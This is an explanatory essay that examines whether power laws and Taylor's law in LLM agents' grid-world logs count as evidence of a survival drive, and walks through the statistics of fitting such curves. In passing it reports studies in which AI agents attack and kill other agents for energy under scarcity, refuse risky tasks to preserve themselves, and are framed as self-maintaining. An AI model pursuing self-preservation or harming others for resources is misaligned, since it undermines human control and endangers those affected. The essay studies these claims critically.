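# When power laws in AI agent behavior count as evidence

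## What is a power law, and what would make one evidence?

Some researchers who run AI agents in simulated worlds fit curves to records of what the agents do. Occasionally the curve is one that biologists know from animals, and the researchers argue from this that the agents have something animals have, such as an instinct to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) reason this way in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, writing that their agents exhibit survival instincts, "following biological patterns including Taylor's law and power-law distributions".

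Ants show how close such a match can be. For *Stochastic modeling of long-legged ant A. gracilipes locomotion in laboratory experiments* (2026), Featherstone, Béraud and colleagues filmed nearly 100 ants, each alone in an acrylic box for about 20 minutes. The ants' pauses followed a power law: most were very short and a few lasted a minute or more. Their runs between pauses followed an exponential curve, which falls much faster at large values. Masumori and Ikegami report the same pairing for their AI agents, whose stays followed a power law and whose moves followed an exponential curve.

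If both fits hold, it is less clear what the ants and the agents would have in common. Featherstone and colleagues do not know why the ants pause. An ant may be taking in its surroundings or saving energy. They also say they have no evidence that the ant produces its motion internally the way their model does. So even for the ants, the curve does not show what causes the behavior.

### Agents and their logs

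An LLM agent consists of a large language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. Each time, the program describes a situation in words, the model names an action, and the program carries it out. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, a grid world modeled on the older Sugarscape, the description lists the nearby food and agents, the agent's remaining energy, and the notes the model wrote on its last three turns. The model replies with a summary, some "thoughts" and a choice of action, such as moving one cell or staying put. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program has to include any information from earlier turns in the new description.

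The log records the positions, actions, energy levels and text from all these steps. Researchers use it to compute quantities such as the dwell time, the number of consecutive time steps an agent stays in one place or state. An agent that stays still for three steps, moves for two and then stays still for one has dwell times of 3, 2 and 1.

Biologists compute the same thing for animals and call each stretch a bout. In *Behavioral sequences across multiple animal species in the wild* (2025), Minasandra, Grout and colleagues put motion-sensing collars on 15 meerkats, nine coatis and five spotted hyenas. They turned the signals into sequences of states such as standing, walking and foraging, and measured how long each bout lasted.

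### Power-law distributions

The name "power law" covers two different things, and the studies of AI agents use both. One is a distribution, a statement about how often values of each size occur. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, give the standard definition: the probability of a value x falls as x to the power −α, where the exponent α is a constant. Real data seldom obey this rule all the way down, so it usually applies only above some minimum value, x_min. For a continuous quantity with α above 1, the share of values at least as large as x is then

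P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1).

With α = 2 and x_min = 1, the share is 1/x. Every tenfold increase in x cuts the share tenfold, whether x goes from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000, so a power law makes a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. For the same reason, an average describes such data badly. Clauset and colleagues give the example of American cities, towns and villages, which had an average population of 8,226 in the 2000 census, although a large part of the population lived in cities hundreds of times that size.

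Two other distributions are alternatives to the power law for the same data. An exponential arises when an agent has the same chance of leaving at every step, however long it has stayed. In a lognormal, the logarithm of the value follows the ordinary bell curve. The table compares the three distributions for invented dwell times of one step or more, with parameters chosen so that they agree at 10 steps.

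| Distribution | At least 1 step | At least 10 steps | At least 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (α = 2) | all | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Lognormal | all | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Exponential | all | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 billion |

The exponential row describes an agent that has about a 23% chance of leaving at each step. Such an agent would practically never stay for 100 steps, so a few very long stays are enough to rule out the exponential. Telling the power law from the lognormal is harder. A log of 1,000 dwell times would contain about ten stays of 100 steps or more under the power law and about one under the lognormal, and adjusting the lognormal's width can narrow that gap. The choice between them therefore depends on a few extreme values, which makes the fitting method important.

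Power laws and lognormals both have heavy tails, which fall more slowly than an exponential, so very large values are more common. Minasandra and colleagues found heavy tails for every behavior they measured in all three species. Some of the animals' distributions fitted a lognormal best, and others a power law with a cutoff at long durations. None fitted an exponential. They also note that power-law waiting times occur between earthquakes and between consecutive e-mails. Heavy tails are thus common in durations, in living things and elsewhere.

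Distances can have heavy tails too. A Lévy walk is a walk whose straight segments have power-law lengths with α between 1 and 3. *Memory in biological Lévy walks from the dynamic-entropy formalism* (Barra and Ladiana, 2026) describes fruit-fly larvae that crawl on plain agar, with nothing to smell, see or eat, in many short runs and an occasional very long one. Termites, marine predators and immune cells called T cells leave similar tracks. Biologists have argued for two decades over whether any of these are true Lévy walks, and why an organism would move that way. The T cells are a reason to be cautious about inferring an instinct from a track, since few people would say a single immune cell has instincts.

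### Taylor's law

The other kind of power law relates two quantities. An example is Taylor's law, variance = a × mean^b across groups, which the ecologist Lionel Roy Taylor described in 1961 for counts of organisms. Suppose one set of field plots averages 10 beetles per plot, with a variance of 50, and another averages 100, with a variance of 5,000. The second set's mean is 10 times as large and its variance is 100 times as large, so b is 2 (and a is 0.5).

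Taylor's law is not about tails. The counts within each set of plots could follow a bell curve, with no extreme values, and the law would still hold. A thousand dwell times from a single agent may have a very heavy tail, but they can't test Taylor's law, which needs several groups to compare. The exponents are also unrelated. α measures how steep a tail is and b measures how fast the spread grows with the average, so an α of 2 in one study doesn't support a b of 2 in another.

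Researchers have also reported Taylor's law outside ecology, in fields including physics, finance and linguistics, usually with b between 1 and 2 (Allegri, Nauta and De Domenico, 2026, *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling*). Taylor's law is a different subject from the "scaling laws" for language models, which relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to the computing power used to train it.

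### Drives and null models

A drive is an internal state that makes an agent pursue an outcome across situations, even when doing so sets back its other goals. Masumori and Ikegami use the term in a similar way when they call the survival instinct a fundamental drive and describe it as a tendency to put self-preservation first even when it conflicts with other goals. An agent that walks to nearby food after reading that it will die without energy has responded sensibly to the text, but one such action isn't enough to show a drive. A researcher would also want to see the agent seek energy in other settings and under other wordings, and give up something to get it. A distribution of dwell times from one setting doesn't show whether the agent would do these things.

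Several researchers who study movement do not infer an agent's internal mechanism from the curve that fits its path. In *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026), researchers evolved simulated foragers and tested whether a Lévy walk or a rival model better described their paths. They call the result a comparison of two idealized descriptions, "not evidence that agents explicitly implement either model". *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) explored new terrain in widening loops much like those of ants and bees. Its explanation is that simple control policies may converge on similar search patterns when a searcher sees little of its surroundings and has to survive in them. The need to survive, which training imposed, is part of that explanation, but the agents could search like insects without sharing their mechanism.

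Null models are a standard tool in ecology for patterns with several possible causes. A null model is a process without the claimed property, run through the same analysis to see whether it gives the same result. For example, two birds may often appear together because they have a social bond or because they both like the same feeder. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* recommends building a null model that accounts for the feeder and checking whether any social structure remains.

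The main task is deciding which features of the real data a simulation should keep. *Avoidance dynamics in tiger-leopard coexistence* tests whether tigers and leopards avoid each other on purpose. It simulates each animal separately, using step lengths and turning angles fitted to that animal's track, and confines each one to its home range. The simulated animals move realistically but cannot react to one another. If they stay as far apart as the real animals do, the distance is not evidence of avoidance.

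Beating a null model supports only a limited conclusion, however. Minasandra and colleagues built 30 artificial sequences for each animal that kept the moment-to-moment transitions between states but removed any longer pattern. The chance of a bout ending stayed constant in these sequences, but in the real animals it fell the longer the bout had lasted. This rules out an animal with no memory beyond the present moment. Minasandra and colleagues offer at least two explanations that remain possible, neither of which requires a drive. The behavior may reinforce itself, or the animals may be responding to changing surroundings. Similarly, showing that AI agents differ from a random walk does not by itself show that they have a drive.

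### How much a match is worth

Statisticians and philosophers use the likelihood ratio to express how far an observation should move someone's belief. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. *Inductive Logic*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a rule that follows from Bayes' theorem: the odds on a hypothesis after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes the ratio as the part of the theorem that contains the evidence from the experiment. The starting odds come from elsewhere, and two people may reasonably disagree about them.

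A ratio near 1 is weak evidence. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* describes a hypothetical study of stress hormones in caged finches, in which the data are 1.35 times as likely if the type of cage has no effect as if it has an effect of some stated size. A ratio of 1.35 should hardly change anyone's mind.

Suppose that before opening the log, a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI agent has a survival drive. The researcher expects to see the power-law curve 90% of the time if the agent has the drive and 80% of the time if it does not, and then finds the curve in the log. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would have the drive, and 90 of those would show the curve. The other 900 would lack the drive, and 720 of those would show the curve. So 90 of the 810 agents with the curve would have the drive, or about 11%. Finding the curve has raised the researcher's estimate by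 about one percentage point.

Now suppose that only 5% of agents without a drive show the curve. Then 45 of the 900 show it, agents with a drive make up 90 of the 135 that do, and belief rises from 10% to about 67%. The likelihood ratio has risen from 1.125 to 18, although the agents with a drive behave as before. At the original rates, even someone who began at 50% would end at only 53%. And if every agent with a drive had shown the curve in the original case, belief would have risen from 10% to only about 12%.

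Several weak signatures together support the inference more than one does, but the support grows slowly. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so three signatures with a ratio of 1.125 each would raise the researcher's probability from 10% to about 14%. Signatures from the same log may not be independent, though. Allegri and colleagues show that Taylor's law and two other well-known power laws can all arise together when someone samples a system whose parts occur at different rates. If one ordinary cause produces several of the curves, counting each as separate evidence overstates the case.

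The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that data favor one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1, but he later doubted that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts the problem and argues that calibration can solve it. This dispute does not affect the example above, because the example uses the ratio only to update a stated belief.

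Estimating the probabilities is the harder problem in practice. For agents without a drive, researchers can use a null model. They run a process that has no drive many times, analyze each run exactly as they analyzed the agents, and count how often the curve appears. The probability for agents with a drive is harder to estimate, because a wish to stay alive implies no particular distribution of pauses. An agent bent on survival might sit beside a food source for hundreds of steps, or it might never stop moving. Anyone who claims that the curve is evidence of a drive therefore has to show that the pattern is really in the log and that it would be absent if the agent had no drive.

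## What has been claimed about drives in AI agents from power laws?

Masumori and Ikegami posted their Sugarscape study as a preprint on August 18, 2025. Their more direct evidence for drives comes from experiments in which an agent could kill another for its energy or refuse a task that could kill it, but the power-law curves are their main link between the agents and biology.

### The simulated world

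Masumori and Ikegami built a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which each agent has a store of energy. Moving one cell uses 2 units, staying put uses 1, and producing a new agent uses 150. An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 units and the source disappears, though new ones appear over time. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the program removes it. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, and attack each other. An attack kills the target and transfers its energy to the attacker.

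An agent sees a 5 by 5 block of cells centered on itself, and its messages reach a 7 by 7 block. The program can describe the view to the model as a list of relative coordinates or as a map made of text characters. Agents gathered two to three times as much energy with the coordinates, so Masumori and Ikegami used them from then on. The best forager, GPT-4.1, reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps.

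The study tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as retired in February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 in June. OpenAI will shut down its four on January 14, 2027. Google's *model versions* gives October 16, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for the two Gemini models, but the study used earlier preview versions. The experiments can no longer be repeated with some of these models, and there is little time left to repeat them with the others.

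It is unclear which model to use to repeat the Taylor's law result, which comes only from GPT-4o-mini. Masumori and Ikegami give the version as "gpt-4o-mini-2025-04-16", but OpenAI dates its GPT-4o mini to July 18, 2024. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, April 16, 2025 is the date for o4-mini, a different model with a similar name. The version they give may be a typo.

### What the model reads

Masumori and Ikegami stress that they gave the agents no survival goal, and the prompt in their appendix confirms this. It lists the possible actions and how much energy each one uses, explains how to read the coordinates, and lets the model choose an action.

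However, the same prompt contains a good deal about life and death. It includes the sentence "If your energy drops below zero, you die", and it describes attacking as a way to kill other agents and get their energy. On every turn, the model also receives a status sheet with the agent's name, parent, descendants, age in "steps survived" and past attackers. The available actions always include reproduction. Before choosing an action, the model has to fill in a section headed "Please describe your thoughts and feelings."

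The model has no stated goal, but it is given a character to play that has a family and a food supply and can die. A language model continues text in ways that fit what came before, and a character like this one would normally want to live. Masumori and Ikegami tested some of the wording by replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and the agents behaved much as before. They don't describe a version without death, descendants or feelings, which would be a more useful comparison.

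It is also uncertain which prompt produced the scaling results. Masumori and Ikegami write that the system prompt, which contains the rules, was the same in all experiments. But the printed version lists sharing and attacking as actions and allows reproduction only while there are fewer than 60 agents. In the experiment that produced the Taylor's law fit, they switched off sharing and attacking and let the population grow without limit. Either the prompt had different rules in that experiment, or it described actions the agents could not take.

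The appendix includes one complete turn by Agent0, from a later experiment with 24 agents. Agent0 has 343 units of energy, enough to reproduce twice. Four energy sources are within two moves of it, so it could gain 50 units by using 4. It stays where it is and sends the others a message that it is "maintaining position for environmental assessment" and will coordinate "to optimize colony sustainability". The fixed rules never mention a colony, but the agent's own note from the previous step does.

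Agent0's three stored notes are nearly identical, and its new note is similar. Each stored note mentions a continuing assessment or observation, multiple energy sources and an "adaptive exploration strategy". The program stores notes for only three steps, but a model that copies its last note into the next one can keep the same content in its notes indefinitely. This could affect how long agents stay in one place. One turn can't show how common this was, but this turn fits poorly with Masumori and Ikegami's remark that agents rarely ignored energy sources.

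The size of the agents' view is also unclear from this turn. Agent0's view lists several objects three cells away, which are within range of a 7 by 7 view but not a 5 by 5 one.

### The curves and the conclusions drawn from them

The first result is from Masumori and Ikegami, who found that agents foraging alone moved long distances more often than a random walk would. They concluded that this showed "goal-directed exploration rather than purely local search". The distributions of distances looked similar for different models, which they took as a sign that sophisticated foraging rules emerge reliably. They also compared the behavior to area-restricted search, in which an animal searches closely where it has recently found food and travels faster elsewhere. They do not say that the distances follow a power law, so this result can't be cited as evidence of a Lévy walk.

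The other two results come from the reproduction experiment, which used only GPT-4o-mini because the larger models were too expensive to run for a growing population. Food was plentiful, few agents died, and the population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units, but a substantial minority saved up much more first. Nobody had told the agents to reproduce, so Masumori and Ikegami saw a hint of "intrinsic reproductive drives".

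They then worked out, for each agent, the mean and the variance of its energy when it reproduced. Here each agent is one of the groups that Taylor's law compares. The fitted relation was

variance = 1.06 × mean^1.80,

with an R² of 0.816, meaning that the fit accounts for about 82% of the variation. Under this formula, an agent that averaged 200 units at reproduction would have a standard deviation of about 121 units, and one that averaged 400 would have about 226. The spread grows almost in step with the average.

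Masumori and Ikegami say the relation resembles Taylor's law in biological populations, "demonstrating emergent behavioral diversity despite identical initial conditions". Some diversity was to be expected, because the agents started with the same instructions but in different places, with different food around them, and the models ran at a setting that adds some randomness to each reply.

The strategy labels are also less informative than they seem. One passage describes agents that save up energy before reproducing as conservative. A paragraph later, the savers are called "risk-tolerant", and the agents that reproduce at low energy are called conservative. If the same behavior can be described as either cautious or bold, the data provide little basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

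For their third result, Masumori and Ikegami measured how long agents stayed put and how long they kept moving. They report that the lengths of stays followed a power law with α = 4.03, and the lengths of moves followed an exponential curve with "α = 4.02". From this they infer that "decisions about when to remain stationary involve complex considerations", while movement follows simpler rules of chance.

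An exponential curve has no exponent α, so the second number is hard to interpret, and the possible readings describe very different agents. It could be a rate per step, but then about 98% of moving spells would end after a single step, which would be strange for an agent that forages. It could be an average length of about four steps. Or it could be the exponent of a power law that was fitted to the moves for comparison and then rejected.

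None of the three results came from agents under serious threat. The solitary foragers had food available, and hardly any agents died in the reproduction experiment. A survival drive might still operate in comfortable conditions, as hunger does in a well-fed animal. If the curves reflect such a drive, it would help to know whether they change when survival becomes difficult, but Masumori and Ikegami report no scaling fits from their scarcity experiments.

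### What the study does not report

The appendix's section on analytical methods covers only the Vicsek order parameter, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the degree to which a group of agents is moving in the same direction. This measure is unrelated to the three results above. Only the figures, their captions and a few sentences of text describe those results.

| Result | Reported | Not reported |
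|---|---|---|
| Movement distances | More long movements than in a random walk | How distance was defined, how the random walk worked, how many movements there were |
| Energy at reproduction | a = 1.06, b = 1.80, R² = 0.816 | Fitting method, number of agents, number of reproductions per agent |
| Length of stays | Power law, α = 4.03 | Fitting method, x_min, goodness of fit, rival distributions, number of stays |
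| Length of moves | Exponential, "α = 4.02" | Meaning of the number, fitting method, goodness of fit, rival distributions, number of moves |

Some of these gaps change what the results mean. An agent can move only one cell per step, so a long "movement distance" must combine several steps. It might be the length of a straight run or the distance between the agent's positions at the start and end of a fixed period. An agent that simply walks toward visible food would do well on either measure, but the two measures can give quite different curves.

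The missing x_min matters just as much. With α = 4.03, only about one stay in 1,070 would last at least ten times as long as the minimum. If x_min is one step, stays of ten steps or more are rare, and it would take thousands of stays to see more than a few. If x_min is ten steps, the power law describes only stays of at least that length, which may leave out most of the agents' stays.

It is also unclear what counts as a stay. On each turn an agent moves in one of four directions, stays, or reproduces. The figure's caption contrasts "stay" with "non-stay" behavior. If reproducing counts as non-stay, an agent that stays for five steps, reproduces, and stays for five more has two five-step stays, even though it never left its cell.

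The important figure missing for Taylor's law is the number of reproductions per agent. An agent needs at least two to have a variance, and a variance based on two or three values is very unreliable. In an exponentially growing population, most agents are young, so many would have reproduced only once or twice by the end of the run. The R² of 0.816 doesn't show how many points the line was fitted to or how reliable each one is.

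Nobody can check the fits from the paper, because it omits these details and doesn't link to the logs or the code. The omissions don't show that the fits are wrong.

### Survival reasoning from human text

Masumori and Ikegami attribute what they saw to the survival reasoning in the models' training text. People often write about getting resources, avoiding danger and looking after their families, and language models absorb the habits of reasoning in this writing as they learn to predict it. On this account, nobody has to program a survival instinct.

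If a model has absorbed human survival reasoning, that would explain why an agent looks for food when its energy is low, and it might explain Agent0's concern for its colony. It is much less clear that it would explain the curves. Masumori and Ikegami don't explain why such a model's pause times should follow a power law with an exponent near 4, or why its variance should grow as the mean to the power 1.80. Without that step, the curves don't support the explanation, even if the curves are real and the explanation is correct.

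The paper's wording also shifts, from "survival-oriented heuristics" in the abstract to "genuine survival instincts" in the section on scarcity and "survival instinct-like behaviors" in the conclusion. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that may apply only in situations like those in the training text, whereas an instinct, as the paper defines it, takes priority over other goals.

Near its end, the paper leaves open whether the behaviors reflect "genuine goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching" and suggests examining the models' neural networks to find out. The suggestion is reasonable, but it is also a large concession. A drive is an internal state, and the scaling results can't settle the question because they all describe outward behavior.

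### What later papers did with the claim

No one seems to have published a replication of the three fits. The study is cited in other work on simulated agents, including *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) and *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026).

At least one later paper states the claim more strongly than the original study did. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) writes that earlier work has demonstrated survival instincts in LLM agents. He credits the study to the wrong authors and says that GPT-4o and Gemini both attacked more than 80% of the time under scarcity. Masumori and Ikegami's table lists 83.3% for GPT-4o and 50% for the two Gemini models. The Gemini mistake is easy to make because their abstract names all three models and then gives a rate of "over 80%" for the strongest ones.

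Pasichnyk makes a similar argument from a different curve. Under the Yerkes–Dodson law, which began with experiments on mice in 1908, performance is best at a moderate level of stress. Pasichnyk ran agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a grid world and varied how much food they needed per turn. In his main experiment, the agents made 11 and 12 trades in two runs at the lowest level, then 12, 29, 16 and 8 as the requirement rose. He calls this a Yerkes–Dodson curve for AI agents.

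The peak comes from a single run, as he acknowledges. His appendix also lists two earlier trial runs at the lowest of those pressure levels, both on an older version of the simulator. One had 4 trades and the other had 37, more than the supposed peak. Chance and small changes to the software could therefore produce a hump of this size even if stress had no effect.

Other teams have also built survival simulations. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes one for studying how agents cooperate under pressure to survive and, like Masumori and Ikegami, traces the human-like behavior of language models to their training data. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a grid world where LLM agents gather energy, reproduce and die. Its code and data are public, so another team could measure stays and movements there and look for power laws without running any agents.

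Masumori and Ikegami have since moved from agents on a grid to agents on the real internet in *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). Six agents ran for about twelve weeks on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They had long-term memory, their own websites and accounts, and a budget that shrank with each call to the model. An agent that used up its budget counted as dead.

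None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs before its initial money ran out, so the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. After about 85 days, one agent made the project's first independent sale, a $5 book of its own essays. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much weaker at finding and solving problems in order to keep itself running. These poor results give little support for a drive, but they don't rule one out, since an animal can want food badly and still fail to find any.

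The most striking change in the agents' behavior came after the researchers edited their prompt in late April. The prompt that came with the agents' software called the agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed this and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then began to post far more often without anyone writing to them first. Masumori and colleagues admit that they "cannot cleanly separate emergence from the reframing". The Sugarscape prompt, which mentions parents, descendants and death, has the same problem, but the researchers didn't raise it there.

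*OpenLife* does not apply Taylor's law, fit power laws or measure dwell times, although its twelve weeks of time-stamped activity would have suited all three. It counts spontaneous messages, measures how distinct the agents' writing became and maps who talked to whom. It cites the 2025 study only for its evidence of self-preservation under scarcity. Other measures may have seemed more useful for agents that write rather than walk around a grid. Its later argument that language models may have a latent tendency to maintain themselves does not use the power-law curves.

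## How can one tell whether data follow a power law?

Masumori and Ikegami report an exponent for their agents' stays but not the method they used to estimate it. Common methods can return very different exponents for the same data, and they all return one even when the data do not follow a power law. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers fitted the curve and checked the fit.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

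In the traditional method, a researcher counts how often each value occurs, plots the counts on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line by least squares and reads α from the slope. Clauset and colleagues trace this method to Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth at the end of the 19th century. Researchers often also report R² and treat a high value as a sign that the power law fits.

Data that don't follow a power law can still give a high R². Suppose an agent has the same chance of leaving its cell at every step, so the lengths of its stays follow an exponential curve. If someone plots the exact frequencies of stays of 1 to 10 steps on logarithmic axes, the points visibly bend, but the best straight line has an R² of 0.91, whatever the chance of leaving.

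A lognormal can look even straighter. It forms a parabola on logarithmic axes, and the parabola bends less as the distribution gets wider. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) fitted lognormals to the tails of data from five electricity utilities. Most of the lognormals were so wide that a straight line was an acceptable approximation, and a formal comparison could not distinguish between the lognormal and the power law.

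The slope is unreliable even when the data do follow a power law. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, drew 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5, estimated α in several ways, and repeated the experiment 50 times. A straight line through all the points gave an average estimate of 1.59, 36% too low. Grouping the values into logarithmic bins, which widen toward the tail, still gave an estimate 29% too low.

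Bauke (2007), in *Parameter estimation for power-law distributions by maximum likelihood methods*, ran the same test 500 times. He confirmed the first bias but found a much smaller one with logarithmic bins. He suspected the result depends on how the researcher chooses the bins.

| Method (true α = 2.5) | Goldstein and colleagues | Bauke |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all points | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| Line through logarithmic bins | 1.78 | 2.40 |
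| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Most of the bias comes from rare values. In 10,000 draws from this distribution, the number 200 should appear about 0.013 times on average. If it appears once, the plot shows it at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, about 76 times too high. If it doesn't appear, the plot leaves it out, because zero has no logarithm. The rare values that appear therefore raise the end of the line, and the missing ones don't lower it.

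Least squares makes this worse because it assumes that every point is equally accurate. The number 1 appears about 7,450 times in such a sample, and chance typically changes that count by less than 1%. A value that appears once could easily have appeared twice or not at all, yet least squares gives both points the same weight. Some researchers instead plot the share of values at or above each size, which smooths the tail. But each share includes all the larger values, so the errors are not independent, and least squares assumes that they are.

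These mistakes have been common in biology. James and Plank (2007), in *On fitting power laws to ecological data*, looked at 24 papers that fitted power laws to animal movements, body sizes or the spread of seeds and young. Only six clearly fitted the distribution correctly, and 12 used R² to measure fit.

One of the papers fitted a power law to the movements of grey seals. The example James and Plank reanalyzed had 96 movements, ranging from 2 to 15 km. The line on the log-log plot gave α = 1.26, but a power law matching that line would have to start at 31 km, twice the length of the longest movement. Other researchers later reanalyzed the data and got an exponent of 0.8, which is impossible for a power law without an upper limit because the probabilities would not add up to 1. James and Plank got 2.05 by maximum likelihood, but found that an exponential distribution fitted the movements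 far better than any power law.

### The method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Clauset and colleagues replaced the straight-line fit with a procedure that many fields now use. It estimates the exponent α, finds where the power law begins, tests whether the fit is plausible, and compares the power law with other distributions.

To estimate α, they use maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that would have made the observed values most probable. For a continuous quantity with n values at or above x_min, the estimate is

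α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min),

and its standard error is about (α̂ − 1)/√n. Suppose an animal pauses for 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and x_min is 1 minute. The logarithms add up to 4.16, so α̂ is 1 + 4/4.16, or 1.96, with a standard error of 0.48. Four pauses are far too few. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values for a reliable estimate of α, and many more to show that the distribution is a power law in the first place.

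Whole numbers, such as counts of time steps, need a different version of the formula, which a computer has to solve numerically. Using the continuous version instead can make the estimate of α far too high when x_min is small. On 10,000 whole numbers with a true α of 2.5 and x_min = 1, the continuous version gave 4.46.

The researcher next chooses x_min. If it is too low, the fit includes data that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, the fit leaves out data that do. Clauset and colleagues try many values. For each one, they fit α and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative share of the data and the share that the fitted curve predicts. They keep the x_min with the smallest distance.

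The choice of x_min can decide the result. James and Plank fitted the sizes of 789 New Zealand farms and found that a power law fit better than an exponential only when x_min was between 250 and 1,810 hectares. The estimated exponent ranged from 2 to 3.3 depending on x_min. Ferres and Gonçalves (2026), in *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, sorted mobile-phone users by whether a lognormal or a truncated power law better described their movements. They did this once with the same x_min for everyone and once with an x_min chosen separately for each user, and the two classifications agreed for only 43.6% of users.

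Choosing x_min freely can also leave very little data to fit. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of the weights on links in large networks, the power law passed the test only where the fitted tail held roughly 0.009% of the links. Such a fit may be correct for those links, but it doesn't describe the other 99.99%.

### Testing the fit and comparing rivals

Even a true power law produces data that stray from the curve by chance. To find out how far they should stray, Clauset and colleagues use a bootstrap test:

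1. They measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the real data and the fitted power law.
2. They generate artificial data sets of the same size that follow the fitted power law above x_min and resemble the real data below it.
3. They fit a new power law to each artificial data set, exactly as they did for the real one, and measure its distance.
4. They count how often the artificial distance is larger than the real one. This share is the p-value.

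They reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. To get a p-value accurate to two decimal places, they recommend generating about 2,500 artificial data sets. A small p-value here counts against the researcher's claim, which is the opposite of what many readers will be used to.

A large p-value doesn't prove that data follow a power law, especially when the sample is small. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 values from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three. With so few values, the test could not rule out a power law for the lognormal and exponential samples.

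The procedure therefore ends by comparing the power law directly with a rival, such as a lognormal or an exponential. Clauset and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio of the power law's likelihood to the rival's. A positive number favors the power law and a negative one favors the rival. A further test checks whether the number is too far from zero to be explained by chance. Quite often it isn't, and the data don't settle which fits better. Because the ratio only compares two curves, even a large one in favor of the power law wouldn't show whether the agent has a drive.

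A truncated power law, whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, needs a modified comparison because it includes the pure power law as a special case and so always fits the data used for fitting at least as well. *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026), which examines unspent amounts of bitcoin, therefore scores each curve on data kept out of the fit. An extra parameter that only captures chance features of the fitted data does not improve the score on the held-out data.

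Clauset and colleagues tried their procedure on 24 data sets that others had described as following power laws, including the sizes of cities, wars, blackouts and wildfires. Seventeen passed the bootstrap test. The seven that failed included earthquakes and the fortunes of the richest Americans.

The power law did worse in comparisons with rival distributions. Clauset and colleagues found it truly convincing in only one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. For almost a dozen data sets, the truncated version fitted clearly better than the pure one. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files that computer users downloaded, and the power law had already failed its own test on that one. For cities, wars, books and several others, both the power law and the lognormal remained plausible. They concluded that telling the two apart usually takes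 an extremely large data set.

### An exponent of 4.03 in whole steps

The exponent that Masumori and Ikegami report for stays shows how much data such a comparison can need. Suppose that α really is 4.03 and that the power law starts at one step. A stay of exactly x steps then has probability

x^−4.03 / ζ(4.03), where ζ(4.03) = 1 + 2^−4.03 + 3^−4.03 + … ≈ 1.080.

A stay of one step has probability 1/1.080, or about 93%. Only about one stay in 3,000 would last ten steps or more. This is rarer than the one in 1,070 that the continuous formula gives, because when stays are counted in whole steps, so many last only the minimum of one step.

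The table shows how many stays of each length to expect in a log of 1,000 stays. It compares the power law with an exponential and a lognormal rounded up to whole steps, both with parameters chosen to give the same share of one-step stays as the power law.

| Distribution | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 to 9 steps | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (α = 4.03) | 926 | 57 | 11 | 6 | 0.3 |
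| Lognormal | 926 | 57 | 11 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Exponential | 926 | 69 | 5 | 0.4 | almost 0 |

A log of this size would usually be enough to reject the exponential, which predicts too few stays of three steps or more. It would not help in choosing between the power law and the lognormal, because their expected numbers differ by less than one stay in every column.

So the data could support the claim that the agents' chance of leaving was not constant much more easily than they could support a power law. That weaker claim may be enough for Masumori and Ikegami's contrast between stays and moves, but the comparison with biological power laws requires a power law.

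Collecting more data is slow. An agent that alternates between staying and moving can have at most 100 separate stays in 200 steps. It would take 3,000 stays to expect one that lasts ten steps or more, which means at least 30 such agents, each active for the whole run. Even then, a single long stay would not show that the curve is straight from 1 to 10 steps.

With α at 4.03, the tail also falls off fairly quickly. A power law has a finite variance when α is above 3, and here the average stay would be 1.1 steps with a standard deviation of about half a step. The average describes these stays well, unlike the average population of American towns. Such a high exponent is also unusual. Clauset and colleagues write that α typically lies between 2 and 3, and only one of their 24 data sets, the number of papers per mathematician, had an exponent above 4. In that data set, the power law began at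 133 papers.

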